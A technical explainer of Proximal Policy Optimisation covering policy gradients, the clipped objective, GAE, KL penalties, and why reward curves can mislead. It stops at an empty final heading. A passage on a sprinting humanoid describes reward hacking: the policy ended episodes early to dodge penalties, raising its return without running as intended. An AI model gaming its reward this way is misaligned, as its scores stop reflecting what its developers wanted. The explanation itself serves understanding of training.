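# Proximal Policy Optimisation and why its reward curves can mislead about policy quality

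## Policies, rewards and training curves

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. PPO changes the program's behaviour in small steps, each meant to make better-scoring actions a little more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They wanted the reliability of an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, in an algorithm that was much simpler to program. OpenAI had already made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm by the time it announced the method.

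As of 2026, engineers use PPO to teach robots to walk and run, and language model developers use it or closely related methods to train models after their initial training on text. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid with PPO in simulation. The physical robot then ran 100 metres in about 14 seconds, at an average of 7.14 metres per second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says PPO is popular because it is simple, stable and easy to adapt, though it is neither the most elegant method in its family nor always the most data-efficient.

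Most people monitor a PPO training run by watching its average reward curve. That curve can rise while the learned behaviour gets worse.

### A robot learning to walk

The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* is a simulated robot that researchers use as a standard test. It has a torso, two legs and two arms, and the stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Learning runs in a loop. The program receives the robot's *situation* (called *state* in the literature) as 348 numbers, including joint angles, speeds and forces. It responds with an *action*, which here consists of 17 torques at the robot's joints. The simulator then computes the next 0.015 seconds of physics and returns a new situation and a reward.

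The *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions. In PPO it is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions instead of one fixed choice. For their simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used a small network to set the centre of a bell curve for each torque, then drew the torque at random from that curve. This randomness matters because the algorithm can only learn that a slightly stiffer knee works better if the policy sometimes produces one.

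A *rollout* is one run of the policy from start to finish. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first page of a course, also calls it a trajectory or an episode. A Humanoid rollout ends when the torso's height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres, which normally means a fall, or after 1,000 steps (15 seconds of simulated time). PPO needs a great many rollouts. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes running 4,096 copies of the simulation in parallel.

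The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. In Humanoid, the robot earns 5 points per step for staying up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus small deductions for large torques and hard contacts. Before deductions, a robot that stands still for the whole rollout earns 5,000 points, and one that walks at 1 metre per second throughout earns 6,250. A robot that runs at 4 metres per second earns 10 points per step, so if it falls after 500 steps, it has the same return as the robot that stands still.

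Some versions of the return *discount* later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value, and standing still is worth roughly 500 points instead of 5,000. According to OpenAI's course, practitioners often aim for the plain sum but use discounting in the algorithm's internal estimates. The numbers on a training plot can therefore be on quite a different scale from those used in the updates.

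### The same loop with text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes how this fits the loop. The situation is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new situation is the old text plus that token, so there is no physics to simulate. A special token ends both the response and the rollout. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives a single score for the whole response. That score might come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons of responses, or from a program that checks the answer.

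So the model may take thousands of actions for a single reward. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained a model on mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. In another of their tasks, the model operates a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and the text can reach 65,536 tokens. The walking robot, by contrast, gets a reward every 0.015 seconds.

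The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes another view, in which the entire response is one action and the rollout has a single step. For that reason, training code usually leaves out discounting, so the first token counts as much as the last. PPO's formulas still work token by token because the policy gives each token a probability.

### Advantage and the critic

A return is one number for perhaps a thousand actions, and it does not show which of them helped. PPO therefore works with the *advantage*: how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Suppose the humanoid is in mid-stride, and from that position the policy collects 3,000 more points on average. If a harder push with the left foot leads to 3,040 on average, the push has an advantage of +40, and an update should make it more likely. A stumble that leads to 2,900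 has an advantage of −100. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a first and then carries on as usual.

Nobody knows V exactly, so PPO trains a second network, the *critic* or value network, to predict it. The simplest method, described in OpenAI's *Part 3*, from the same course, is to adjust the critic to shrink the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The critic can be quite inaccurate and still help training. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found that on a simulated two-legged walker the critic's predictions were off by about 50 per cent, yet policies trained without the critic's predictions as a baseline had rewards lower by almost a factor of ten.

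The critic has become optional in training language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. Wei and colleagues write that early training on human feedback relied mostly on PPO, and that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. Interest in critics has since revived. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts. GRPO often matched or outperformed it with larger batches, though on the longer and harder robot tasks PPO sometimes stayed ahead at every batch size tested.

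How widely PPO is used today depends on what counts as PPO. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training language-model agents, which seems to conflict with the account that critics have been abandoned. The difference is partly in naming, because GRPO keeps the objective that PPO maximises and replaces only the advantage estimate. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) can therefore describe modern training systems in general as using PPO's objective. Many of the problems with PPO's reward curves can also affect GRPO's.

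### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. With two possible actions at probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.33 nats, and a policy that always picks the same action has zero entropy. Because a policy with very low entropy hardly tries anything new, Schulman and colleagues allow a small entropy bonus in the quantity PPO maximises, though they left it out of their main robot experiments.

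*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take each action, multiply its old probability by the logarithm of the old probability over the new one, and add up the results. If an update moves a policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204 nats.

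That is a typical size for a single PPO step. Schulman and colleagues measured about 0.02 for the first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A jump from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.51 nats, 25 times as much. The order of the two distributions also affects the result, but very little for small changes (swapping them in the worked example gives 0.0201).

Researchers use KL divergence to compare the policies just before and just after an update, to check that the step was small. With language models, they also commonly compare the current policy with a *reference policy*, the fixed model from which training started. Small steps can still add up to a large total drift if many of them go in the same direction. Papers report KL divergence either per token or per response, so the same drift can appear as an average of 0.02 nats per token or as 10 nats for a 500-token response.

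### Surrogate, return and intended outcome

A *reward curve* plots the average return of recent rollouts against the amount of training. People count training in simulator steps for robots and often in updates for language models. Schulman and colleagues, for instance, scored each robot run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes.

The height of such a curve is hard to interpret without the reward formula. In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simpler two-legged robot, staying up earns 1 point a step and speed has a weight of 1, so walking at 1 metre per second doubles the return for standing still, whereas in Humanoid it adds only a quarter. A Humanoid curve that levels off at 5,000 could come from a robot that stands motionless or from one that sprints and falls. The average return is the same in both cases, but a video or a plot of rollout length would show the difference.

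Behind the curve lie three quantities that are easy to run together.

PPO cannot test every small change to the network on fresh rollouts, so it maximises a *surrogate objective* computed from a batch it has already collected. For each recorded action, it multiplies the estimated advantage by the *probability ratio*, the action's new probability divided by its old one, with a clip that removes the incentive for large changes. OpenAI's course warns that the simplest related objective stops tracking performance after the first optimisation step on a batch, and recommends watching the average return in training logs instead.

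The *training return*, plotted on the reward curve, is the reward the policy collects when it is run again. Because it comes from new behaviour, it can fall even when the surrogate objective has just risen.

The *intended outcome* is what the designers wanted. For the humanoid, that is fast, steady walking. For the mathematics model, it would usually be sound reasoning, and a correct final answer is only a sign of that. The algorithm does not receive the intended outcome as an input, so the reward serves as a proxy. Huang and colleagues found a gap between the two when training their sprinting robot. Part of their reward scored how closely the robot's motion resembled reference recordings. When that part could go negative, the policy learned to end its episodes early, since a short rollout collected fewer penalties. This raised the return, but the robot did not run as intended. Such behaviour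 is usually called reward hacking.

If the surrogate objective rises while the return falls, the problem is in the optimisation, and better advantage estimates or smaller steps may help. A better optimiser will not help if the return rises while the intended outcome gets worse, and may well make the outcome worse still, because the policy is being optimised for the wrong reward.

Papers use "true reward" for two different things, which makes them easy to confuse. Ilyas and colleagues mean the return the policy actually collects, as opposed to the surrogate objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) mean the designers' goal, as opposed to the *proxy reward* they trained on. In one of their traffic simulations, where they trained the policy with PPO, the true reward depended on commuting time and the proxy was the cars' average speed, which Ilyas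 and colleagues would have called the true reward.

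## How PPO updates a policy

PPO is a policy gradient method. The policy network has thousands of adjustable numbers (billions in a language model), called *parameters* and written together as θ. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return rises fastest. Training repeatedly estimates this direction from rollouts and takes a small step along it. PPO added a simple way to take many steps on one batch of rollouts without badly degrading the policy.

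### The policy gradient estimator

The return depends on a physics simulator, a game or a grading program, and in general nobody can differentiate those. Policy gradient methods get around this with some algebra. Write P(τ) for the probability that the policy produces a particular rollout τ, and R(τ) for that rollout's return. The expected return J is the sum of P(τ) · R(τ) over all possible rollouts. Changing θ changes only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

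∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) · ∇log P(τ).

P(τ) is a product with one factor for each action the policy chose and one for each response of the simulator. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the simulator's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Only the policy's log-probabilities remain, which any neural network library can differentiate.

The estimator that Schulman and colleagues start from in the PPO paper weights each action by its advantage instead of the whole return:

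ĝ = average over recorded steps of ∇log π(a | s) · Â.

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and Â is an estimate of the advantage. A step in this direction tends to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Weighting by the advantage gives a less noisy gradient estimate than weighting by the return. Suppose two actions, each with probability 0.5, lead to returns of 102 and 100. One parameter controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Weighting by the raw return gives +51 or −50 per sample. The average is the correct gradient, +0.5, but it takes thousands of samples to see it through the noise. Subtracting the average return of 101 gives advantages of +1 and −1. The first action then gives 0.5 × 1 and the second gives −0.5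 × −1, so every sample gives exactly +0.5.

Subtracting the average does not change the average update, because action probabilities always add up to one. A quantity that is the same for all actions in a situation pushes some probabilities up and others down, and these pushes cancel on average. The subtraction never removes all the noise in real tasks, but *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) states that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

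### Why repeated steps do damage

The formula for ĝ is valid only for rollouts from the current policy, so once a single step has changed the policy, the batch is strictly speaking out of date. Collecting rollouts takes a lot of resources, so using each batch for only one step is a considerable waste. The survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes this as the main drawback of earlier methods.

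Repeated gradient steps on the same batch can drive an action's probability towards zero, perhaps because of one unlucky sample. Software computes ĝ by differentiating the average of log π(a | s) · Â, so repeated steps amount to maximising that average. If an action has an advantage of −2, its term is −2 × ln 0.5 = 1.39 at a probability of 0.5, 9.2 at 0.01 and 18.4 at 0.0001. The term has no upper limit, so an optimiser can keep improving the objective by lowering the probability further.

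Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on this objective often ruined the policy by changing it too much. The damage can persist because the ruined policy generates the next batch of data. For example, if an update makes a walking robot fall over immediately, its next rollouts will mostly contain data about falling.

### The probability ratio

A better objective has to account for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy under consideration. The standard tool is *importance sampling*, which reweights old samples so that they can stand in for new ones. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.50 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.65, each recorded instance should count 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3 times. This is the probability ratio,

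r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

and the simplest surrogate objective is the average of r · Â over the batch.

Each ratio corrects for the choice of one action, but not for the different situations that a different policy reaches. Multiplying the ratios along the whole rollout would fix that, but the products can become extremely large or small. If every ratio in a 1,000-step rollout is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. A handful of rollouts would dominate the batch. So the surrogate uses single-step ratios, on the assumption that the new policy visits the same situations as the old one.

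That assumption is harmless for very small steps. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) show in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the surrogate and the true expected return have the same gradient at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true return, but the matching gradients don't determine how small the step must be.

The proof also helps to explain where the error comes from. If the old and new policies run side by side and usually pick the same action, the surrogate correctly values the first action on which they disagree, since both have visited the same situations up to that point. It misses the effect of later disagreements. If the policies disagree on a fraction α of actions, the error grows roughly with α², so doubling the size of a change can quadruple the error. For the humanoid, leaning forward slightly more might look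 good in every situation in the batch, because the batch contains none in which the robot was already leaning too far.

### The trust region

Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. It rests on a guarantee. Let G be the gain that the surrogate predicts, added up over the discounted steps of a rollout. Then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ G − C · (largest KL divergence in any situation), with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²,

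where γ is the discount factor and A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. If an update makes the right-hand side positive, the return must rise. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update would never get worse, provided that it knew the advantages exactly.

The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, a typical size for a PPO step, would result in a penalty of 792 even if it occurred in only one situation. The predicted gain cannot exceed 100, because the discounted steps of a rollout add up to at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee would allow only tiny updates.

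Schulman and colleagues therefore kept the general idea and loosened the details. TRPO solves

maximise the average of r · Â, subject to average KL(old, new) ≤ δ.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) replaced the penalty with a hard limit, δ, and the worst case over all situations with an average over the batch. After these changes, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The paper used δ = 0.01 for all its robot experiments. It also tested a related method with a fixed penalty coefficient, using the best value from a range. That method did well on two easier tasks but never learned to move a simulated hopper or walker forward, while TRPO learned both gaits. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses similar reasoning for language models, starting from the same bound and replacing the worst case with a batch average.

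To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the constraint with a quadratic one. It finds a direction with the conjugate gradient method, then shortens the step if necessary. TRPO's inventors wrote that this takes only slightly more computation than the gradient itself, but *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* says the steps require an extremely large amount of computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* criticises TRPO for being complicated and for not working with networks that contain random noise or share parameters between the policy and the critic.

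### The clipped objective

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough. It maximises

the average of min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ).

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows an example for an action that had a probability of 0.50 under the old policy.

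| Advantage | New probability | r | r · Â | Clipped version | Term (the minimum) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| +2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Remains |
| −2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |
| −2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Remains |

Once the good action's probability passes 0.60, its term stays at 2.4, so this sample contributes no gradient. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.35, which is the wrong direction, the term is 1.4 and its gradient pushes the probability back up. For the bad action, the gradient disappears once the probability drops below 0.40. If the probability has risen to 0.65, the full penalty of −2.6 applies, and its gradient pushes the probability back down.

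The policy can easily move the wrong way on a particular action because the same parameters determine its behaviour in every situation. A step that helps on most of the batch may lower the probability of a good action elsewhere. PPO therefore needs the minimum as well as the clip. With clipping alone, the good action at 0.35 would have a constant term of 1.6, whose gradient is zero, so that term could not correct the mistake.

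The minimum also makes the objective pessimistic. Because it takes the smaller of two values, it can never exceed the plain surrogate, r · Â. PPO limits the gain it counts from a large change that looks beneficial, but counts the full loss from one that looks harmful. That is sensible when the advantages are noisy estimates, since a +2 in the batch may be partly luck. But the objective is pessimistic only relative to the surrogate, which may itself overestimate the return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that the clipped objective is not generally a lower bound on the actual improvement, so TRPO's theoretical guarantee does not carry over.

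OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* gives an equivalent form that is easier to remember. Each sample's term is r · Â, up to a ceiling of (1 + ε)Â for a positive advantage and (1 − ε)Â for a negative one. In the table, the ceilings are 2.4 and −1.6.

At the start of an update, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. The first gradient step is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step, and clipping can matter only from the second step on. The clipping range is relative to an action's old probability. With ε = 0.2, the objective favours raising a good action's probability from 0.50 to at most 0.60, or from 0.01 to at most 0.012. For an action at 0.90, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach.

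Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy too far from the old one, but the policy can still change more than intended. OpenAI's code therefore also stops the update early if the average KL divergence between the old and new policies grows too large.

### Estimating the advantages

Everything so far depends on Â, which PPO has to estimate from rewards and the critic's predictions. The 2017 paper uses *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues. Its building block is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

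δ = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation).

The TD error measures how much better one step turned out than the critic had predicted. Suppose a rollout ends after three steps with rewards of 1, 1 and 8, and the critic predicted returns of 10, 12 and 9 from the three situations. With γ = 0.99,

δ₁ = 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88

δ₂ = 1 + 0.99 × 9 − 12 = −2.09

δ₃ = 8 + 0 − 9 = −1.00.

One could use these directly as advantages. The first action would then get +2.88, mostly because the critic predicted a return of 12 from the next situation, and that prediction may be wrong. One could instead add up the actual discounted rewards, 1 + 0.99 + 7.84 = 9.83, and subtract the original prediction of 10, which gives the first action −0.17. This figure does not depend on the later predictions, but it includes all the luck of the remaining rollout.

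GAE blends the two with a number λ between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

It is easiest to calculate backwards. With λ = 0.95, the value in the 2017 experiments, γλ is 0.9405, and

Â₃ = −1.00

Â₂ = −2.09 + 0.9405 × (−1.00) = −3.03

Â₁ = 2.88 + 0.9405 × (−3.03) = 0.03.

So the same first action has an advantage of 2.88 with λ = 0, roughly zero with λ = 0.95, and −0.17 with λ = 1. The choice of λ can determine whether PPO makes an action more or less likely.

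Lowering λ generally makes the estimates less noisy but more sensitive to the critic's errors. Lowering the discount factor γ also reduces noise. However, if the goal is the plain sum of rewards, a γ below 1 distorts the estimate even with a perfect critic, because it gives less weight to an action's delayed effects. A λ below 1 distorts the estimate only if the critic is inaccurate. As a rule of thumb, γ = 0.99 keeps effects up to about 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead, and combining it with λ = 0.95 gives most weight to TD errors within about 17 steps. For the simulated humanoid, those are 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a second.

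Schulman and colleagues generally got their best results on simulated robots with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, and poor results with λ = 0. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks and found that λ = 0.9 worked well on all five.

### The critic loss and the entropy bonus

PPO trains the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction and a target return for each recorded situation. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a line-by-line guide to OpenAI's code, gives the target as the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the three-step example, the targets are 10.03, 8.97 and 8.00, so training mainly corrects the prediction of 12, which was too high.

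PPO calculates the advantages before it updates the critic, and this order matters. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case of a critic that has already fitted the batch perfectly. All the TD errors, and therefore the advantages, would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

If the policy and critic share parameters, a single objective has to cover both:

clipped objective − c₁ · (squared critic error) + c₂ · (entropy).

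For Atari video games, Schulman and colleagues set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.01, which makes the entropy bonus small. Moving from action probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) adds only about 0.004 to the objective, whereas raising the probability of an action with an advantage of 1 by one per cent adds 0.01 to that action's term. The main robot experiments had no entropy bonus and used separate networks for the policy and value function, so only the clipped objective trained the policy.

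### One full iteration

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it. N copies of the simulator run in parallel for T steps each, and the program then makes K passes, or *epochs*, over the N × T records. (Schulman and colleagues call the parallel copies "actors", but elsewhere the word often means the policy network, as in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* in the documentation for verl, a library for training language models.) With the 2017 settings for Atari, one iteration goes as follows.

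1. Run the current policy in 8 copies of the game for 128 steps each. For each of the 1,024 steps, store the situation, the action, the action's probability, the reward and the critic's prediction.
2. Calculate the advantages backwards from the last step. If the game is still going at step 128, use the critic's prediction for the next situation in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet.
3. Shuffle the 1,024 records and split them into 4 *minibatches* of 256. For each minibatch, compute the new probabilities, the ratios and the combined objective, then take one gradient step.
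4. Do this for 3 epochs, which makes 12 gradient steps in all. The stored probabilities and advantages stay fixed throughout.
5. Discard the data. The updated policy becomes the old policy for the next iteration.

Because T is fixed, the program can learn from a game before it ends. For example, it can work through a game of 100,000 steps in pieces of 128 steps.

The robot experiments reused data far more heavily, which the clip was meant to make safe. They used T = 2,048, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs. With one copy of the simulator, that makes 320 gradient steps per batch, and a run of one million simulator steps contains nearly 500 batches.

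OpenAI's code also includes steps that the formulas leave out. One, described in ICLR Blog Track's guide, rescales the advantages within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Advantages of −1, −3 and −5 become roughly +1.2, 0 and −1.2. An action that did worse than the critic predicted can therefore still become more likely if its advantage is above the minibatch average. The rescaling also means that multiplying every reward by ten barely changes the policy's update once the critic has adjusted to the new scale. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this rescaling made little difference to performance, and that a second clip in the code, on the critic's loss, made results worse.

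### The adaptive KL penalty and the 2017 comparison

The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO with no clip, which is closer to TRPO's theory. It maximises the average of

r · Â − β · KL(old, new),

and adjusts β after each update. The programmer picks a target KL divergence, for example 0.01. If the measured divergence comes out above 1.5 times the target (0.015), the program doubles β for the next update. If it comes out below the target divided by 1.5 (about 0.0067), the program halves β. Occasionally an update overshoots the target by a wide margin, and the rule does not undo it, but Schulman and colleagues found such cases rare.

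"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared versions of PPO's objective on seven simulated robot tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Each setting had three runs of one million steps per task, each with a different random seed. The paper rescaled the final average rewards for each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Objective | Average normalised score |
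|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL, target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL, target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL, target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL, β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL, β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL, β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed KL, β = 10 | 0.69 |

PPO clearly scored far better with clipping or a KL penalty than with neither. With neither, its average score was worse than that of a random policy, mainly because of a very negative score on HalfCheetah. The evidence that clipping beats a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but clipping with ε = 0.3 scored below several of the penalties. Each setting was also run with only three seeds per task, and the table gives no margins of error.

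Later evidence supports the choice of clipping, at least for simulated robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's objective with several alternatives, and it did best on four of their five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When they chose the best settings for each objective separately, PPO still did best on the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid, neither of which was in the 2017 comparison. Plain policy gradients did worse on every task, probably because they cannot handle repeated passes over the same data. The researchers recommend starting with ε = 0.25 and trying both lower and higher values.

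### What the update depends on

All these experiments scored policies by the reward they collected, which is also the only information about the task that enters a PPO update. The probability ratio compares two versions of the policy, the clip range is a constant, and the entropy bonus depends only on how spread out the action probabilities are. Rewards affect the policy only through the advantages, and the critic used to estimate the advantages learns from the same rewards.

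Suppose the humanoid can continue from some position with either a normal stride or an odd sideways hop. If both earn the same reward and lead to states with the same predicted return, they have the same TD error. If the rest of the rollout also goes equally well, they have the same advantage, and PPO reinforces the hop as strongly as the stride, regardless of which one the designers wanted.

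## Where the clipped objective and the measured return part

An update can raise PPO's surrogate objective while lowering the return, even when both use the same reward and the advantage estimates are perfect. This can happen because the surrogate averages over the states the old policy visited, while the return depends on the states the new policy will visit.

### The performance difference identity

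An exact formula connects the expected returns of two policies. Sham Kakade and John Langford published it in 2002, and Schulman and colleagues built TRPO on it:

J(new) − J(old) = Σ_s d_new(s) · Σ_a π_new(a | s) · A_old(s, a).

Here d_new(s) is the expected number of times the new policy visits situation s in a rollout, with later visits discounted. The proof uses the fact that an advantage is the expected value of reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation). When we add up the advantages along a rollout of the new policy, discounting as usual, each V(next situation) cancels against the V(current situation) of the following step. This leaves the rollout's return minus the old policy's expected return from the same start.

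The new policy's state distribution, d_new, is unknown until that policy is run. The surrogate therefore replaces it with d_old, the old policy's state distribution, which the recorded batch provides, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

A two-step task shows how much this can matter. A robot first either stays upright, for a return of 10, or leans forward. If it leans, it can then step steadily, for a return of 14, or push off hard, for a return of 4. The old policy leans 10 per cent of the time, and after leaning it pushes off hard 10 per cent of the time. Its average return is 13 from the leaning position and 10.3 overall. Leaning therefore has an advantage of +2.7, and staying upright has an advantage of −0.3. From the leaning position, a steady step has an advantage of +1 and a hard push has an advantage of −9.

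Suppose the same parameters control both choices, and an update raises both probabilities to 50 per cent. The first choice gains 0.5 × 2.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.2. The second loses 4 points whenever the robot is leaning. The surrogate weights that loss by 0.1, how often the robot leaned under the old policy, so the predicted change is 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8. But under the new policy the robot leans half the time, so the true change is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and the average return drops from 10.3 to 9.5.

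If the update had raised both probabilities only to 12 per cent, the surrogate would have predicted +0.040 and the return would have risen by 0.036. Both probability ratios would then have been 1.2, the upper edge of PPO's usual clipping range, compared with 5 in the case where the surrogate has the wrong sign.

### What remains of TRPO's guarantee

TRPO's lower bound accounts for this error by subtracting a KL penalty from G, the gain that the surrogate predicts. The bound also assumes exact advantages. PPO estimates its advantages from a critic and a finite batch, and its clipped objective contains no KL divergence, either at the worst state or averaged over states.

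There is a version of the bound that fits PPO better. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, rewrite a later result in terms of the probability ratio r:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ G − ξγ / (1 − γ)² · (average of |r − 1|),

where ξ is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any situation. This gives a reason for keeping ratios near 1. It doesn't justify the usual clipping range, though. With γ = 0.99, G can be at most 100ξ, and the penalty is 9,900ξ times the average of |r − 1|. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once the ratios differ from 1 by more than about 1 per cent on average, and PPO typically clips at 20 per cent.

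### Why clipping does not limit the change

A sample's probability ratio can move outside the 20 per cent range. Once it has left the range in the favoured direction, the sample's gradient is zero, so no gradient from that sample pulls it back. Updates from other samples still change the shared network and can move the ratio further out.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a small enough gradient step moves a clipped sample's probability ratio further outside the clipping range if the gradient of the whole objective points even partly in that direction. They checked one million samples on benchmark tasks, and this condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of them, depending on the task. They saw ratios above 4 on almost all the tasks, against an intended maximum of 1.2.

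An example adapted from *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) shows how a probability can pass its clipping limit. Two situations, x and y, reach the last layer of the network as single numbers, 1 for x and 4 for y. There are two possible actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and the first has a positive advantage in both situations. Raising its probability in x raises it even faster in y. The probability in y reaches the clipping limit of 0.60 when the probability in x is about 0.525. The sample from y then stops contributing to the gradient, but updates from x continue to raise both probabilities until the one in x also reaches 0.60. By then the probability in y is about 0.84, which is 1.67 times its original value.

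The optimiser adds to the overshoot, because PPO usually runs with Adam, which carries momentum from earlier gradients into later steps. When Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) set the clipping range to zero in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, policies could still benefit from many passes over each batch. They say this is probably because the first step can already move a ratio well past the limit, and momentum then moves it further.

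A second gap is that the clip applies only to actions the old policy took. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the recorded action's ratio is exactly 1. Yet the KL divergence is 1.2 nats, about 60 times the size of a typical PPO step, and it grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, which choose each token from a very large vocabulary. Xie and colleagues reply that this is an extreme case built on a single sample. In a large batch, other samples would usually cover the other actions.

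The average policy change can stay small even when individual ratios are far out of range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured both on the simulated humanoid in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, but with well-tuned settings the average KL divergence stayed within the bound they used for TRPO. So clipping, combined with a suitable learning rate, can roughly limit the average update.

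Wang and colleagues replaced the flat part of the objective with a slope that pushes samples outside the range back towards the limit. Xie and colleagues dropped the clip and subtracted a penalty proportional to (r − 1)², so each sample's term is highest at the edge of the range and falls beyond it. Both groups report better control of the policy change and higher returns than with standard PPO.

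All these methods compare the new policy with the one that collected the latest batch. PPO resets that comparison at every iteration, so the clip at best limits how fast the policy changes. An action's probability can start at 0.01, grow by a factor of 1.2 per iteration, and pass 0.5 after 22 iterations without breaking the limit. The 2017 robot runs had far more than 22 iterations. Keeping a policy near its starting point requires a separate penalty, which developers often add when they train language models.

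### Measuring the surrogate against the return

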